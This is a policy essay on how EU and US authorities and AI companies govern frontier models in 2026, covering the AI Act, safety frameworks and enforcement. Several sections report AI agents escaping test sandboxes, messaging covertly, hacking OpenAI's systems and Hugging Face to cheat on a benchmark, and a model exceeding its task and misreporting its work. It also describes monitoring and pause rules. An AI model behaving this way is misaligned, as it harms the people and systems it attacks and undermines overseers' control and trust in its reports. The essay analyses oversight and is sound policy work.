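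Not every country found it easy to set up a national supervisor. In comments on the Omnibus, Ireland supported looking further at a German suggestion to allow more time for this, or else a standstill before the Commission took late countries to court (Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). In August 2026, a year after the deadline for naming supervisors, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still noted that enforcement would depend on countries designating their authorities and funding them properly. The comparison with Oakland is limited, though, because a late supervisor in one country weakens the law there but doesn't stop it elsewhere.

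### Powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had three main powers over these models, which it exercises through its AI Office. Christoph describes them as steps that build on each other:

1. The office can demand documents and information.
2. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
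3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can call on the company to fix the problem, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

A company that breaks the rules can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% is more than €9 billion. Withholding information or access carries a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million, so a company that expects the evidence to prove a serious breach might prefer to withhold it and pay the smaller fine.

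Lawyers disagree about how strong the third power is. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the office can't restrict models from the European market and can do no more than impose fines. Christoph's reading fits the law better on the first point, since the law lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the measures the Commission can request. But Scannell is right that the company has to carry out the measure, and that the main penalty for refusing is a fine. He also doubts that a restriction would achieve much if people could still reach the model over the internet.

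The Commission needed the power to demand access before it took effect in August. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the Commission could not compel the company to let European officials examine it, and a spokesman could only promise to secure access "if needed" once the new powers began, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September, five months after the announcement, the agency was testing the model's successor, Mythos 5.

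### Who does the work

In June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff. The office sent its first round of information requests to more than 30 companies, so by either count it has little more than one specialist per company.

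The office is getting more staff, but they may not help much with frontier models. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that it is getting 38 more people. The Omnibus also makes the office newly responsible for supervising AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI inside very large online platforms. The Commission estimated that this work would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work, leaving a need for 38 more. If these are the same 38 posts, they cover the new work and do not reduce the existing shortage.

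The money for the new posts was to come from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund. Centralising the work should be cheaper, because the Commission thought national authorities would have needed 117 people to do it. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

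Skilled staff are also hard to hire because AI companies want them too. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and on specialised safety firms, but it still has to choose which cases deserve their time. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who fears that the office will devote all its resources to hacking and loss of control and neglect fundamental rights. Passing one broad law creates this problem for a coalition, because its members can agree on the text and then compete for the same 40 inspectors.

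Enforcement can also cause political trouble. The Trump administration has attacked EU digital rules that affect American companies, and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Bertuzzi that the administration might treat action under the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. The US government has no formal say in EU fines, but fear of its reaction may still influence officials' decisions.

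### The first investigations and the research exemption

The office's first big test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

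The outcome of the investigations may depend on whether the law covers these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet placed on the market. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but it's unclear whether a laboratory test counts as real-world testing if the model escapes.

The Commission has given two reasons for thinking it can act. It told Joana Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers must assess and reduce systemic risk "across the entire lifecycle of the model," from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. It also told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP who helped negotiate the law, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty." He thinks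 the law needs updating if the exemption covers such escapes.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says the question is hard because the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on sale. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute answers that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that has left its test environment and is operating in the real world.

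Uuk's reading fits the law's purpose better. Developers have to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and this duty would achieve little if it began only after the most dangerous tests. But his argument is clearest about what happens after a model escapes, when it is too late to require a safer test. To require one in time, the Commission needs the broader claim that the duties apply before anything goes wrong.

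That claim may be easier to defend for some models than for others. Nolan reports that one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. A duty covering a model's whole life, including the months before release, suits a product but is harder to apply to a model that will never go on sale. Yet exempting such models would let a company keep its most capable system outside the law by not selling it.

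The Commission might avoid the question by settling. If a company under investigation offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators could require limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. A binding commitment like this could make tests safer within months, while a court case might take years. But the next company to lose control of a prototype could still claim the exemption.

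### The American route

The US government moved much faster in the summer of 2026, without a new law. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with cyber security. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), officials use a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models," and developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

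The order doesn't specify what officials should do with the 30 days or directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, already evaluated models before release and had agreements with five leading developers. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new arrangement would connect with the centre's work or run alongside it. In Pressman and Wildavsky's terms, the order may have added another set of clearances.

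Within a month of the order, the government was using a far stronger tool, export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. To comply, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and offer it in restricted tiers.

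The American government's speed was an advantage. It acted within weeks, while the models were still new. The AI Act gave the Commission power over frontier models only two years after entering into force, and by early December the Commission had not publicly restricted any. If Mythos 5 could have helped criminals break into hospitals' computer systems, acting early might have given the hospitals time to repair them.

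But people outside the government can't tell whether anyone used the time in this way. Nolan writes that officials acted with few rules and little transparency. Developers had no published standard for which capabilities would lead to a suspension or what would end it. A reader of the June order would have concluded that companies didn't need permission to release a model, but a few weeks later it turned out that in practice they might need it.

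This uncertainty causes several problems. A company can't build safeguards to meet a standard it has never seen. Officials who can suspend a model without giving public reasons can favor a friendly company or punish a critic, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Developers may also be less willing to hand over models early under the voluntary access scheme if what officials find could keep those models off the market, although they might cooperate in the hope of avoiding a suspension.

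Foreign customers bore some of the harm. On 14 July a committee of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about American control over access to frontier models, as Lexie White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. A government that fears losing access at short notice has more reason to fund its own models, so more developers may join the race. That would hurt the prospects of slowing down through an agreement among a few countries.

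The European route is too slow to stop a dangerous release planned for next month, and the American route produces decisions that nobody can predict or check. A law could combine the two by setting public criteria in advance and allowing a short hold that lapses unless a judge extends it. Such a hold would also have improved Anthropic's draft bill. If such a law had existed in June, the government could have stopped Mythos 5 just as quickly, and OpenAI would have known what to expect.

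### Early signs that a law is failing

The lack of fines in the first few months is not a bad sign in itself. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, began to apply to the largest ones in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Christoph thinks platforms still took the law more seriously once the Commission began asking detailed questions and publishing preliminary findings. Opening the AI investigations in December or January would be about as fast as the Commission was with X.

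It is more worrying when a regulator learns about accidents from the news. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that Brussels had heard about the Hugging Face break-in from "a corporate blog." The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier incident in May. OpenAI did report that its agents had occupied a dormant German wiki in the spring, but the Commission wouldn't say when the company reported it (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

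Sometimes a serious event doesn't fit any of the law's categories. Under the code of practice, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that when agents fill an abandoned website with messages to each other, the event doesn't clearly fit either category. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover such events either. One gap like this is normal in a new law, but it is a bad sign if the regulator sees the gap and doesn't change the categories.

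Unclear wording can do similar damage if nobody with authority interprets it. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing its GPT-5.3 Codex model without safeguards that the company's safety framework required. The dispute was over whether the framework's wording required them for this model. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure how long a model can work on its own, which was part of the test for requiring the safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him (Fortune, 2026). Until a regulator or court rules on such a dispute, the company's interpretation stands, and other companies can copy it.

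Delays are harder to judge. The first postponement of the high-risk rules, made because the standards weren't ready, may have corrected an unrealistic timetable. A second postponement shortly before December 2027 would suggest that companies had learned to wait for the deadline to move. Progress on the standards should give some warning of a second delay, since a company can't do much with a standard that appears a few weeks before it has to comply.

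The most direct way to check whether the law is working is to ask what companies have done differently because of it. They might have delayed a release, closed off a test environment or reported an accident they would once have kept quiet. Documents are weaker evidence, because a company can produce them without changing how it builds or tests anything. If the AI Office has collected thousands of pages by the end of 2027 and can't point to one such change, more staff and larger fines probably won't be enough to make the law work.

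## Company promises and whether they are kept

Most of the restraint frontier developers have shown so far has come from their own promises. The new American state laws mainly require developers to write down their promises and follow them, so the laws' effect also depends on how good the promises are and whether companies keep them.

### How a safety framework works

A company safety framework is a set of if-then commitments that a developer writes for itself. The developer picks dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and defines levels of capability for each. It tests new models to see which level they reach, and each level requires certain safeguards. The framework should also specify what happens if a model reaches a level before the safeguards are ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development in that case.

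OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must not release a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore runs the tests, interprets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards.

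### Scoring the promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect their model weights. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the public had no evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its weights without disclosing it, since companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security.

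At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. OpenAI (2025) published a report on its own progress shortly before Paris, but a company's account of itself is weak evidence. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published by then, using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These scores measure the quality of the promises, so a company could keep all its promises and still score badly.

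Both studies relied on public documents. METR's newer *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment conducted inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their participation. It examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would go rogue, but did not score compliance.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

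Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also complained that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness, and said that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which RAND called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible."

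Competition was another reason. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to publish a report on its risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it says the goals are not "hard commitments."

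In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no company's safety commitments were worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

Some of Anthropic's reasons are better than others. It makes sense to rewrite a security standard that is impossible to meet. Ambiguous tests are a reason to write clearer thresholds, or to treat a doubtful case as if the model had crossed the threshold, which Anthropic says it was already doing. The argument about competition is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when the promise already meant pausing while others carried on. Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise, such as pausing for two months and resuming if nobody followed, much like the conditional pause that Geoffrey Irving later described.

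In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly. It could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would never have had to pause. Semafor reported that one board member described the old approach as tying themselves "to the mast." But that comparison suggests a reason to keep the pledge, since Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to get loose.

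### The Hugging Face break-in

Five months later, an accident at OpenAI raised the question of whether a company would apply its strictest threshold to its own model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff were testing how well several models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated and with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. The agents got out, exchanged messages through channels they weren't supposed to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A model that OpenAI used only for internal research did most of this.

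The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The cheating did not improve their scores.

One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand the significance of those messages, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it with its own models until 20 July.

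Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Was the model "critical"?

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

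Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* that several experts thought the models had met this standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had done so. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed that the standard was met on a plain reading, but saw room for dispute because the flaws the agents exploited might not have covered every level of severity.

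A model needs to meet only one of the two descriptions, so that doubt doesn't settle the matter. To deny that the models could plan and carry out a new attack, someone would have to argue that Hugging Face was not a well-protected target or that the attack was not really new. Arguing that the agents had too much guidance would be odd, because nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated as Critical. This implies that the model behind the break-in never received the designation, but the announcement doesn't explain why.

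OpenAI did slow down, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output. The public therefore got some of the benefits of a halt, but only because OpenAI chose to slow down. Nobody ruled on whether the promise applied, so the same argument could start again after the next accident.

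Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI also began rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Both companies began revising their frameworks as the most demanding parts came closer to applying. One innocent explanation is that people in 2023 couldn't foresee the models of 2026, but a company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise would probably revise its framework at the same point.

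### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI showed clearer restraint in September. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). On 28 September it also confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

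Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar." Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

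This is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release that is only weeks away. But it was a fairly easy case. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back. OpenAI was also under public pressure after the summer's accidents, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Holding back a model that customers would love and that was dangerous only to other people would be more impressive.

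### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on observations of current models.

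Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The threshold usefully included expectations, so Anthropic could act without first settling what its current models had already done. But basing the decision on future models also let Anthropic avoid saying whether it had missed an earlier crossing of the threshold, which METR thought plausible for its July models.

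The declaration would have mattered more a year earlier, when Anthropic still pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The steps Anthropic announced on 30 November include a 14-day wait before using new models in research. Amodei presented these steps as voluntary.

### What an outsider can check

People outside a company can check a promise only if it is specific and they can see the relevant evidence. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is hard to check, because two honest people with all the evidence could disagree about whether the company kept it. OpenAI's new rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is much easier to check. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An evaluator with the alert records could check whether they acted in time. The rule also settles in advance what happens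 if the evidence is inconclusive.

Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators it promised in September, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. It's too early to judge Anthropic's arrangement, but METR's work in 2026 gives some idea of how evaluators' access works in practice.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the public could see |
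|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, March | An unredacted version and other materials | A redacted report and METR's review |
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Some information that the companies kept private | A report in which, unless METR noted otherwise, redactions hid nothing else important to its conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's February report on automated research | Five hidden passages, an internal review, some monitoring results and details of a staff survey | METR's criticisms, without all the evidence |
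| Assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | The conclusion, without most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Access to private material clearly helped METR criticise Anthropic. Anthropic's report on automated research cited a survey of its staff about their use of its model. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. The questions were listed in a private document, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so a reader of the public report would have had much more trouble judging the survey.

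Anthropic may have had a fair reason for its redactions in November, but no company should make the final decision about what evidence about itself the public can see. A government agency, or a second evaluator under the same duty of secrecy, could examine the redacted material and state publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a promise to pause would cost a company $500 million, and getting caught breaking it would cost $2 billion in lost customers and staff. If evaluators have a 10% chance of catching a breach, breaking the promise costs $200 million on average, so a company that cares only about money breaks it. If they have a 40% chance, breaking it costs $800 million on average, so the company keeps it. But better inspection doesn't help much if the company can simply change the promise.

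If the company can also announce a revised policy without the pause, at a cost of $100 million in bad publicity, it will do so whenever evaluators have more than a 5% chance of catching it breaking the original one. Inspection then makes the company more honest without getting it to pause.

Frameworks change often. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February and May 2026. Some of these changes may have been improvements, and a company shouldn't have to keep a rule that has stopped making sense. But a company could promise that any weaker version would take effect only after six months' notice, and never for a model already in training. Outsiders would then have time to object, and the company couldn't drop a safeguard just to accommodate its next model.

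### When promises lead to laws

Voluntary promises can prepare the way for a law by showing that a safeguard works and how much it costs. Anthropic introduced stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 and found them feasible at a reasonable cost. Lawmakers have also drawn on company frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

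But none of the state laws requires a framework to include a pause. When Anthropic replaced its firm commitments with public goals, it said it had borrowed partly from the transparency approach it had been supporting for legislation, so the lighter legal standard helped the company justify promising less.

A company can also keep its legal duties separate from its more ambitious promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping them separate lets OpenAI respond to new dangers without waiting for a legislature. But if regulators enforce only the legal document, OpenAI can weaken the Preparedness Framework whenever it likes.

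Whether a promise leads to a law probably depends a good deal on how much the company gives up to keep it. A company that holds back a valuable model has a strong reason to want a law that makes its rivals do the same. OpenAI called for shared limits in late November on the grounds that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company that gives up almost nothing has no such reason, and it can use its promise to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. Legislators should therefore be most suspicious of the promises that companies find easiest to make.

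Broken or inadequate promises can lead to laws too. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, EconoTimes reports. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to have safeguards. OpenAI has already adopted many voluntarily, but it couldn't remove any the court ordered by publishing a new version of its framework.
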